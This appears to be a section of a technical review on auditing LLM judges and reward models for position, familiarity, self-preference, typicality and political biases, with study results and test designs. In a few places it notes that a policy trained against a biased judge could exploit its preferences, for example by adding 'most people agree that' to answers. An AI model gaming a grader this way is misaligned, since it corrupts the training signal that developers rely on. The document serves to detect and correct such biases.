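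The 2024 finding that judges are lenient toward factual errors is harder to update. One CALM test deliberately breaks the reasoning in the better answer, so the judge should change its verdict. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to change it in 35% of cases beyond chance and the 2026 judges in 2 to 10%, but GPT-4o already failed in only 1%. The test uses mostly mathematics and science questions with definite answers, so the result may not extend to a wrong fact in a long, fluent essay. The effect of CALM's fake references has also changed, as the section on citations explains.

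### Less biased, not unbiased

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit from July 2026, Yang, Hou and Yang found larger position effects. They tested four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four releases of MiniMax M2 on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Swapping the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen model's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. On their padding test, the measured bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen model and roughly 0.13 for MiniMax. The more accurate judges were less biased, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and the rate of position flips across the eight judges. However, results from eight models in two families on one set of questions cannot show that higher accuracy will reduce bias elsewhere.

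The newest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts, which seems to conflict with the near absence of position bias in the October study. Part of the difference comes from the counting method, since Yang and colleagues report raw flips. In the October data, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 also changed about 15% of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the answers, but they changed about 9% when the researchers sent the same prompt again, a difference of about 6 percentage points. The MiniMax figure may include some of this inconsistency, although the low-randomness setting in the July audit should have limited it. LLMBar is also a harder set than CALM's, and position has more influence when a judge is unsure.

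Inconsistency in a judge's choices adds noise to the reward, and a preference for one position adds bias. Showing the judge every pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for the position bias and reduces the noise somewhat.

Counting flips can also miss effects that matter in training. A typed decision model gives a probability that each answer is the better one, so the October study could measure changes too small to reverse a verdict. On four of the tests, including those for order and tone, the typical model kept the same verdict but its probability changed by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of the prompts. Someone who uses only the verdict can ignore these changes, but they alter the training signal if the probability is used as the reward. An auditor should therefore test the same output that the training algorithm will receive.

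### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Every test so far starts from an attribute that a researcher thought of. A judge could pass them all and still favour answers that repeat the question's wording or present an idea as new. A policy trained with that judge could exploit these untested preferences, because it is rewarded for any feature that raises the judge's score.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases. It starts with a library of seven known biases and uses a stronger language model, the teacher, to extend it.

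1. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a set of labelled pairs so that each shows a bias drawn at random from the library.
2. The judge under test compares the pairs and explains its verdicts.
3. The researchers keep the cases it got wrong and ask it to justify its mistaken reasoning at greater length, which draws out more of what influenced it.
4. The teacher reads these justifications, names the biases they suggest and merges duplicates.
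5. For each candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate test set, JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. If the judge now makes more errors than before, the candidate joins the library.
6. The cycle repeats, up to four times.

The researchers confirmed between 14 (Qwen3-8B) and 48 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) biases per model in seven small open models, including preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text exactly. Rewriting the wrong answers to show the confirmed biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 on mathematics, where the judges had originally done best. The researchers also used the method to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, on which four of five strong models did no better than guessing.

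Some of the confirmed biases may have no real effect, because a candidate passes if it increases errors by any amount, which could happen by chance. Lai and colleagues report that neither longer answers nor changed conclusions explain their results. However, a stronger model's rewrite could still make a wrong answer more convincing in ways unrelated to the named bias. A plain paraphrase by the same model is the natural control. The method also alters only wrong answers, so it finds features that the judge rewards but misses those it penalizes, such as the padding and emotional tone that made good answers lose so many verdicts in the October tests. An auditor can treat the output as a list of possible biases and check each one with the controlled-pair test, adding the attribute to the better answer in some pairs and to the worse answer in others.

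## Testing a judge for a preference for familiar text and majority opinion

Auditors usually measure how familiar each answer is to the judge and check whether the judge's verdicts correlate with that measure. They can't add familiarity to an answer without changing its words, as they can with headings, because familiarity depends on all of the wording and on the judge's training data.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

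The usual measure is perplexity. As a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens that did come next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and pᵢ is the probability of token i given the question and the earlier tokens. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Some papers leave out the exponential and report the average negative log probability, or surprise, in nats. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a surprise of about 1.39 nats per token.

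The auditor uses the judge to compute the perplexity of both answers in each pair, then groups the pairs by the size of the difference. Within each group, the auditor compares how often the judge and qualified readers pick the more predictable, lower-perplexity answer. Readers may well prefer that answer too, since garbled text is hard to predict, so only the part of the judge's preference that exceeds theirs is familiarity bias.

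The question has to come before the answer when the model computes the probabilities. Without it, the first few tokens of any text are hard to predict, so short answers look unpredictable just because they are short. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, initially left the question out, and a story consisting of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token. The auditor also needs access to the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. Another model can supply the probabilities, but they then measure how familiar the text is to that model instead of the judge.

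### Is it self-preference or familiarity?

A judge finds its own writing easy to predict, so a judge that likes predictable text will appear to favour itself. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued that this accounts for self-preference. They took 33,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, with the human votes, and had eight of the models that wrote them judge the pairs. Their measure of self-preference is

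P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one).

GPT-4 agreed with people on 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs in which they preferred its answer, but on only 118 of the 278 in which they preferred the other answer. Its score is therefore 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520, the highest of the eight.

That figure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so its few losses are likely to include many close calls and careless votes. Even a fair judge would disagree with the voters more often on those pairs. The same effect would push the scores of weak models below zero, and three of the weaker models did have negative scores.

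The perplexity test avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. Wataoka and colleagues could run it on six of the eight models, and four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the models, at a given difference in perplexity, the judge was about as likely to pick the more predictable answer whether or not the pair included its own answer. This is the main evidence that familiarity, not authorship, drives the preference.

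The analysis leaves out GPT-4, the most important case, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured predictable text more than people did, but the dataset had no human votes on those models' own answers. Other explanations remain possible. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists several that researchers have studied, including a judge's ability to recognise its own text and "preference leakage", which occurs when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data.

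If familiarity fully explained a judge's preference for its own text, that preference should disappear once the auditor accounts for perplexity. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) made this check for model families. No judge graded its own answers, so the answers from its family came from other models. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of families in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts in total.

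The obvious calculation is to ask whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than it supports the others. This mostly measures how good Qwen's answers are. Across the four families, the result had a correlation of 0.95 with estimated ability, and it made Qwen look heavily biased (+0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004). Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge:

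lift for family f = support from judge f − average support from the other three judges.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 of the available support, while the other judges gave them 0.544. Yi's answers received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others, so both families gained 0.076 from their own judge. The average gain across all four families was 0.067. Human votes on a subset of pairs gave no sign that real differences in quality explained the gain, although the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

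The average perplexity of an answer was about 2 for a judge from the same family and about 4 for a judge from another. With controls for estimated quality, length and style, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%. When the analysis also included the judge's token probabilities, the figure fell to about 12%, a 61% reduction on the log-odds scale, but remained statistically significant. Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% as the share of the preference that familiarity causes, since good writing could be both easier to predict and more deserving of a win. They also measured probabilities over only the first 400 characters of each answer. Their result supports a weaker version of the argument by Wataoka and colleagues, in which familiarity is associated with much of the preference for related models but something else also seems to contribute.

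In a reward, a preference for familiar text is a more serious problem than self-preference. All the answers in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so a bonus for that policy's writing is shared by the whole group and cancels out, but familiarity varies from answer to answer. Self-preference matters more when the judge compares different models, for example to choose which one to release.

### When people prefer typical text too

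The comparison with human readers can't detect a preference that the readers share. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025, in their paper on a prompting method called verbalized sampling, that the people who label preference data favour typical text, and they called this typicality bias. They modelled the reward that such data teaches as

reward = quality + α log π₀(answer | question),

where π₀ is the probability under the base model, before any preference training, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, summarise the evidence: annotators tended to choose the answer that base models found more likely even when the two answers were equally correct. Matching on correctness leaves room for differences in clarity or usefulness, so part of α could reflect quality.

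The consequences for training follow from a standard result. Developers commonly add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty is proportional to π₀ × exp(reward/β). Substituting the reward above gives

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β).

Suppose three jokes are equally good and the base model produces them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Without typicality bias, training does not change these shares. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3, and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. More preference data would not prevent this narrowing, because the reward model would only learn the annotators' taste more exactly. A weaker penalty makes the narrowing worse.

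This mechanism may not be the main cause of narrow output in every model. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable two model families' stories became at each stage of training. Nearly all of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers and uses no preference pairs. For the Zephyr family, the surprise per token was 24.9% below the base model's after that stage and 24.0% below it after preference training. Typicality bias could still have entered through the example answers, if models trained on human preferences wrote them.

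Narrow output is not inevitable either. When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's survey answers, the variety of the models' answers moved close to that of the respondents. They trained the models by imitation rather than with a learned reward, so their experiments do not test whether training can remove the typicality term.

### Judges before and after post-training

If post-training makes a model write more predictably, it might also make the model reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge. A policy would then lose reward for learning to write more originally. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers have released the model from each training stage: base, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on ranked pairs of answers). OLMo-2 also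 has a final stage of reinforcement learning.

Each of the seven models wrote short stories for ten prompts. Each then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, so no judge read its own family's work. Because base models do not reliably follow instructions, the researchers did not ask for a written verdict. They read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, averaged them over both orders, and fitted

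P(judge picks x over y) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length).

A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story. If b is −0.05, a story that is one nat per token more predictable gains 5 percentage points. The researchers also checked that each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order.

| Judge | b, asked which is better | Picks real story over scrambled one, asked which is better (%) | Same, asked which is more creative (%) |
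|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100 | 95 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 | 97 | 47 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 | 98 | 47 |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98 | 48 |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97 | 88 |
| Zephyr SFT | +0.023 | 88 | 13 |
| Zephyr DPO | +0.076 | 98 | 40 |

The judges' preference for predictable stories barely changed. OLMo-2's final judge moved towards them by about half a percentage point on an average pair, and Zephyr's DPO judge moved the other way. With only ten prompts, these estimates are quite uncertain. The 95% upper bound on the shift is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differ most. OLMo-2's initial preference was only about 2.5 points, so it could have doubled without the study detecting it. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so a judge that liked the later model's stories for other reasons could have hidden a growing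 preference for predictable ones.

This result is compatible with that of Wataoka and colleagues, who compared judges with people rather than with earlier versions of the same judges. A judge could favour predictable text more than people do both before and after post-training. Also, one study used stories and the other used chat answers.

The trained judges did worse when asked which story was "more creative". All of them failed, although both base models still picked the real stories. Most of the trained judges chose "A" regardless of the order, and Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. These are small models, and a frontier judge may well do better. But the check takes little effort, and a developer who puts creativity in a rubric should run it before training on the scores.

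To settle the question, Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to build pairs of equally good stories by one model that differed only in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. Raising the randomness of sampling did, but some of the stories then contradicted themselves. When the two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six of them. An auditor who finds that a judge marks down unpredictable answers should therefore have people check whether those answers are good.

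### Answers that people disagree about

People don't agree on a best answer to many open-ended questions, so a reward that favors one answer may reflect an arbitrary preference. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studies this using 31,250 ratings. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, and each of 10 pairs of answers received another 25 ratings. Most preference datasets have too few labels per item to distinguish a real split in opinion from a careless vote.

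The researchers compared the average human rating with three kinds of model score: the perplexity of the answer under 56 language models, the output of six reward models, and the ratings of four judges. All three kinds of score matched the human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when the human raters disagreed with one another.

Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect judge. If people's ratings of one answer have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. That error hardly matters when the averages run from 2 to 4.5, but it is as large as the whole range when they run from 3.8 to 4. Pairs on which the votes split evenly have the same problem, since their average preferences are all close to zero. An auditor can allow for this by splitting the 25 raters into two groups and checking how well one group's averages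 predict the other's on the same items. Only the amount by which the judge does worse than this should be attributed to the judge.

Lower agreement could also reflect a preference for length or typical wording, or no consistent preference at all, so it doesn't show that the judge favors majority opinion. Any preference the judge does have will still shape the policy, because GRPO amplifies small preferences among answers of similar quality.

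The better-known part of *Artificial Hivemind* reports that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. In its leading example, 25 models asked for a metaphor about time mostly produced one of two, a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes three of its claims.

- **Two clusters.** In responses that the original researchers shared, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving, with many other metaphors making up the rest. There was one dominant idea, not two, so the output was still heavily concentrated.
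- **The baseline.** The original paper compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt that express different ideas already have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The paper treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and 20% to 32% of these different-idea pairs exceed it. The original same-prompt pairs exceed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but nobody has measured how similar human answers would be.
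- **The remedy.** The original paper concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Simply rewording the prompt increased the measured variety, although it did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not re-examine how judges and reward models compare with the 25 raters, so their criticisms don't affect that result. They do weaken any argument that attributes the similarity figures to biased judges.

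### Familiar facts

A judge can also favour familiar content over an answer that does what the user asked. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, call this familiar-knowledge bias and say that it arises with idioms and commonly known facts. In an invented example, a user asks for a new ending to "the early bird" that warns against getting up early. A judge with this bias would prefer "catches the worm" to "is tired by noon", even though only the second answer follows the instruction.

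The researchers wrote or selected 12 pairs of this kind and showed each in both orders. GPT-4o chose correctly in 95.8% of the trials, Llama-3-70B in 75.0%, GPT-3.5 in 45.8% and AutoJ, a model trained as a judge, in 20.8%. Four existing reward models scored between 33.3% and 91.7%. With 24 trials per grader, one verdict changes a score by about 4 percentage points. Park and colleagues built the test from cases that had fooled a set of judges including AutoJ and GPT-3.5, so the selection partly explains those two models' low scores. GPT-4o's score suggests that strong judges could judge most simple cases correctly by 2024. Experts would need to write harder cases, in which the judge does not know that the unfamiliar answer is right.

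### Telling the judge what most people prefer

The bandwagon test in the CALM collection adds a sentence to the judge's prompt saying, for example, that 90% of people prefer answer A. If the judge switches its verdict to A, it is deferring to a reported majority. The test is easy to run because the two answers stay the same.

This test covers much less than its name suggests. In the ulcer example, a judge could ignore a sentence about what most people prefer and still give a higher score to the answer that blames stress, because that claim is common in its training text. A judge that follows the sentence would follow it just as readily if it recommended an eccentric answer, so it is suggestible rather than biased toward mainstream views. During training, the developer writes the judge's prompt and would have no reason to include such a sentence, but the policy writes the answer and could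 learn to add "most people agree that". An auditor concerned about this should put the claim about majority opinion inside the answer and rerun the test.

Testing for a preference for majority opinion requires questions on which the popular belief is wrong. For the ulcer question, the auditor can write four answers that give the correct bacterial explanation and the popular stress explanation, each in ordinary and in unusual wording. Specialists confirm that the unusual versions are as clear as the ordinary ones. If the judge gives lower grades to both unusual versions, it has a familiarity bias. If it gives higher grades to both stress answers, it favors the popular belief. If it prefers the stress answer only when the bacterial explanation is in unusual wording, it can identify the correct answer, but the wording affects its grade more than correctness does.

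## Testing a judge for a tilt on contested questions

Specialists can't settle whether voting should be compulsory the way they can settle what causes stomach ulcers. On contested questions like this, an auditor checks the judge for a viewpoint tilt, a regular gap between the grades it gives to equally well-argued texts on opposite sides.

### The matched test

1. The auditor picks several topics and collects pairs of statements or essays that take opposite positions on each.
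2. The two texts in a pair have about the same length, layout and tone, and the same kind of writer produced both.
3. Readers from both sides rate how well each text argues, without seeing the judge's grades. The auditor drops pairs with unequal ratings.
4. The judge grades each text in a separate call, with no author, party or publication named.
5. For each topic, the auditor calculates

tilt = (mean grade for side A − mean grade for side B) / pooled standard deviation.

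With equal numbers of texts on each side, the pooled standard deviation is √((s_A² + s_B²)/2), where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two sides' grades. Dividing by it puts a judge's 1-to-10 scale and a reward model's arbitrary scale into the same units.

Suppose a judge grades 50 pairs of essays on compulsory voting. The essays in favour average 7.3, the essays against average 6.9, and the grades on each side have a standard deviation of 0.8. The tilt towards compulsory voting is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 1.0, the 95% interval for the tilt runs from about 0.15 to 0.85. Fifty pairs are enough to detect this tilt but not to tell whether it is small or large.

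Results need to be separate for each topic because the tilt of a judge that leans left on climate and right on taxation could average to zero. Pooling the topics also inflates the standard deviation of the grades, since some topics get higher grades whichever side a text takes. GRPO only compares answers to the same question, so a tilt that is small relative to the spread of grades across all topics can be large relative to the spread within a training group.

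### Political statements and reward models

Earlier research had found that language models tended to move left politically during fine-tuning. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, investigated whether reward models could be part of the reason. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, as similar as possible in style and length. Three public reward models, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects, all gave the left-leaning statements a higher average reward. The gap was wider in larger models, but the three models also differ in training data and method, so size may not be the cause.

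These models had learned from human preferences, which include the annotators' opinions. The researchers therefore trained new reward models to tell true statements from false ones, using four datasets: TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw false answers; FEVER, with claims about entities in Wikipedia; SciQ, on school science; and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods generated by language models. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open family of base models, on each dataset and ran each of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size five times. In 11 of the 12, the "truthful" reward model gave left-leaning statements a higher average reward than right-leaning ones. The 12 results are not independent, because they share four datasets and one family of base models.

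Fulay and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the tilt. The first was that the datasets contained political material. They searched for it with keywords and with GPT-3.5, found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and removed it before training the models in these results. The second was that the wording was responsible, for example if "not" appeared more often both in false statements and in right-leaning ones. A simple model that uses only three-word sequences would pick up such a pattern. It reproduced the tilt on the generated facts but showed no clear relation to the tilt on the other three datasets. The researchers did not determine the cause.

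The tilt varied widely by topic. The table gives the reward for right-leaning statements minus the reward for left-leaning ones, calculated by adding each topic's published coefficient to the main effect. The two columns have different scales.

| Topic | Public reward models | "Truthful" reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
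| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

On taxation, both groups of models favoured right-leaning statements. The margin is small, and the published standard errors apply to the separate coefficients, not to their sum, so the reversal may not reflect a real preference.

### What the pairs can and cannot show

One possible explanation for these results is that accurate statements lean left, so any model that learns to reward truth will lean left too. This is plausible for climate change, where a left-leaning statement might be that human activity is warming the planet and governments should therefore cut emissions, and a right-leaning one might be that the science is uncertain. A truthful reward model should score the first statement higher because its science is correct, and as with vaccines and autism, scoring it higher is part of judging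 quality.

The reading works less well for labor unions, the topic in the table with the largest gap among the truthful models. Economists can study how unions affect wages and employment, but whether workers should have more bargaining power is largely a question of values. The reading also doesn't explain why the same models favored right-leaning statements on the death penalty. An auditor can separate the two components by putting the same accurate facts in both texts and changing only the conclusion, so that any remaining gap can't come from the facts. For example, both essays might state that a carbon tax reduces emissions, but one supports the tax and the other opposes it because of its cost to poor households.

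The paired statements may also differ in ways that length and style do not capture. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes one that Fulay and colleagues scored: "LGBTQ+ individuals should have the same rights and protections as any other citizen." Many conservatives would agree with it, so the opposing statement has to reject or qualify something widely accepted. A reward model might prefer the first statement because it is easy to agree with. Fulay and colleagues warn that the model that wrote the pairs could have introduced its own biases.

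*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior stance. If GPT-3.5 Turbo did the same, its left-leaning and right-leaning statements would differ in quality, and the three-word model might not detect the difference. Human readers from both sides could check a sample for this. They would also provide a human comparison, which is missing because nobody asked people which statement in each pair they found better.

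### Whose survey answers a reward model matches

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, avoided machine-written statements by using opinion surveys. The main dataset, OpinionQA, has 493 questions from Pew Research surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Seven public reward models scored every answer option. Elle converted the rewards for each question into shares that add up to one:

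share of option c = exp(r_c) / Σ exp(r),

where r_c is the reward for option c and the sum covers all the options. The shares are then compared with the proportion of each group that chose each option. For ordered options such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the measure is

agreement = average over questions of (1 − W/(N − 1)),

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Agreement is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they sit at opposite ends.

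The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups ranked in a similar order of agreement for each model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The order was most consistent for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.8), and least consistent for education (0.42), ethnicity (0.3) and US citizenship (0.05). The models most closely matched people from the American South who had less formal education, and were further from groups with more extreme political views and some religious groups.

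This seems to contradict the left tilt that Fulay and colleagues found. Different models can't fully explain the discrepancy, because both studies tested UltraRM and a DeBERTa-based model from OpenAssistant. But the two studies also measure different things. Suppose a question has two options, and a reward model gives the left-leaning one a share of 55%.

| Group | Share choosing the left-leaning option (%) | Agreement with the reward model |
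|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 50 | 0.95 |
| Mostly left-leaning | 85 | 0.70 |
| Mostly right-leaning | 15 | 0.60 |

The reward model prefers the left-leaning statement in partisan pairs, yet it agrees most closely with Southerners with less formal education, an evenly divided group. These results are compatible because members of the group differ in their politics and the surveys also cover science and personal relationships.

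Converting rewards into shares may also favour divided groups. If two options receive rewards of 0.2 and 0, their shares are 55% and 45%. Multiplying both rewards by ten changes the shares to 88% and 12%. GRPO would train the policy the same way on either set, because it divides by the standard deviation, but the measured agreement with each group would change. A reward model whose scores are close together will seem to match groups with mixed opinions. This could explain some of the low ranks of the more extreme groups and some of the consistency between models.

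An auditor who wants to predict the effects of training should therefore rely more on the matched test, which shows which of two answers gets the higher reward. The survey method is more useful for finding groups whose opinions a reward model represents badly on questions with more than two sides.

Elle also added prompts to steer the rewards towards a particular group and found no evidence that this overcame the models' biases. Training has had more success, though the comparison is indirect because the two studies used different models and measures. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 7 points over a baseline for reward models that represent minority preferences, on data from seven countries.

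### Values that come from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences may come from the language model it was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, both open model families. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward each model gave every token in its vocabulary. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family").

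Across 54 versions of the questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the models respond to the meaning of the words. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

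The same split appeared in the language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to each word, and found that Llama favoured agency and Gemma communion. They also compared Llama and Gemma models of various sizes. For each token, they took the difference in log probability between the two models and weighted it by the token's average probability, so that words neither model was likely to use had little influence. In all 21 pairings, the weighted difference favoured Llama more for "freedom" than for "love".

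To find out how much preference data can reduce differences that come from the base model, the researchers trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant for the last two thirds. With a different collection, they varied the amount from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and more data reduced the gap. About 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, Alibaba's model family. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model from other developers still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

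Preferring "freedom" to "love" in one-word answers is very different from grading an essay on taxation, and neither word belongs to one political side. The study also compares model families only with one another, so it cannot show which is neutral. It does show that two reward models trained on the same preferences can reward different values, so the base model is a possible source of the tilt that Fulay and colleagues could not explain. All their truthful reward models came from Pythia, so repeating the experiment with other base models would test this directly. Meanwhile, an auditor should rerun the matched test whenever the developer changes a grader's base model, even if the preference data stays the same.

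### Prompted judges and opposing arguments

Few published studies apply a matched test to the prompted judges now in use. The closest is *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), in which Radharapu, Revel and colleagues assembled about 900 questions on which people disagree or the evidence is incomplete, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When a dataset included human votes, they generally kept questions on which no more than 70% of people had chosen the same answer.

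For each question, one copy of a model wrote an answer of at most 100 words for each side, another copy checked that neither answer conceded to the opposing side, and a third judged them. The judge either scored each answer from 0 to 10 or compared the two and could declare a tie. The researchers reversed the order of the answers in half the cases. All five models took a side much more often as judges than when they answered the question themselves and could choose "debatable". A developer therefore can't assume that a model that gives balanced answers in conversation will grade even-handedly.

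A judge's preference for one side on a single question does not establish a tilt, because that side's answer may have been better argued. Radharapu and colleagues found that their judges gave priority to reasoning and presentation. The same model also wrote both answers, so it may have written the stronger one for the side it favours. When the researchers replaced the answers with a bare "yes" or "no", GPT-4o gave very low scores and remained largely neutral, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than the stance. Testing several pairs of answers per question, from different writers, would show whether the judge keeps choosing the same side.

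A judge can also favour common arguments, whichever side they support. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays that make widely shared arguments with essays that make rare ones, in 102 debates. All six evaluators, including two reward models and several prompted judges, preferred the common arguments, and all but one of the comparisons were statistically significant. When asked to assess argument quality, a judge chose the essay with the common argument in 62.0% of comparisons between human-written essays and 63.7% of those between model-written ones. Some arguments may be common because they are good, so part of this preference could be justified. In the audit, both essays in a pair should make similarly common arguments, because otherwise a preference for common arguments could be mistaken for a tilt against a position.

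In the same study, authorship had a far larger effect. When a human and a language model made the same argument, the argument-quality judge preferred the model's full essay 96.2% of the time. An auditor who compares human essays for one side with machine-written essays for the other would mostly measure this preference for machine-written essays.

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, mainly tested how equally seven models treat different countries, but they also checked their judge, the more recent Claude Opus 4.5, for sensitivity to country names. They wrote scenarios about violations of international law, swapped the aggressor and the victim, and had the judge score how unequally a model treated the two versions, on a scale from 0 to 15. Because a biased judge could itself create differences, they then hid the country names and had it score a subset again. Scores on pairs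 of countries in conflict or political tension fell by only 0.20 points more than scores on pairs of fictional countries. This suggests that country names had little effect on the judge's average scores, at least for this task.

The study also shows why the matched test needs controls. Rewording a prompt's opening sentence was enough to produce substantial differences between a model's answers. Swapping the countries increased those differences by 1.24 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.57 for the control pairs. Someone auditing a judge can likewise include control pairs on topics where nobody expects a tilt, such as whether a town should build a library or a swimming pool, and subtract the gap on those pairs from the gap on contested questions.

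*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* notes that it remains an open question how far a judge's own stance affects its verdict when the instructions specify other criteria. A developer who plans to use a particular judge on contested topics will have to test that judge for a tilt.

### Judges that label political stance

Some developers use a judge to rate how far an answer leans to one side, instead of how good it is. The rating could be used in an audit or as part of a reward for balanced answers. Either way, someone has to check what the judge treats as neutral.

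Khetan and Khetan tested three judges (Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet) on a clearly left-leaning control answer, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one. The judges scored each answer from −100 for fully right to +100 for fully left. The averages were 50.1 for the left-leaning answer, −62.3 for the right-leaning one and 15.5 for the balanced one. The judges easily separated the three answers but placed the balanced one left of zero. Because there was only one answer of each kind, the balanced answer may itself have leaned slightly left.

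Seven of the eight models tested had average scores between 24.8 and 38.6. If the judges' true centre is 15.5 rather than zero, those models lean left by about 9 to 23 points, and the lean of the lowest-scoring one is less than half its raw score. The three judges agreed closely, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.84 to 0.91, but judges that share an offset will agree with one another and still be wrong. If a developer gave the highest reward to answers that these judges scored at zero, the policy would have an incentive to write answers about 15 points to the right of the balanced control.

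Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, used differences between scores to avoid this problem. They measured how far 13 models changed their stance when a user stated an opinion or a political identity. A panel of three judges scored each response, and the researchers subtracted the score of a response given when the user stated neither. This removes a judge's offset only if the offset stays the same across conditions, which they assumed. The offset could change if, for instance, a judge places strongly right-leaning answers further from the centre than equally strong left-leaning ones.

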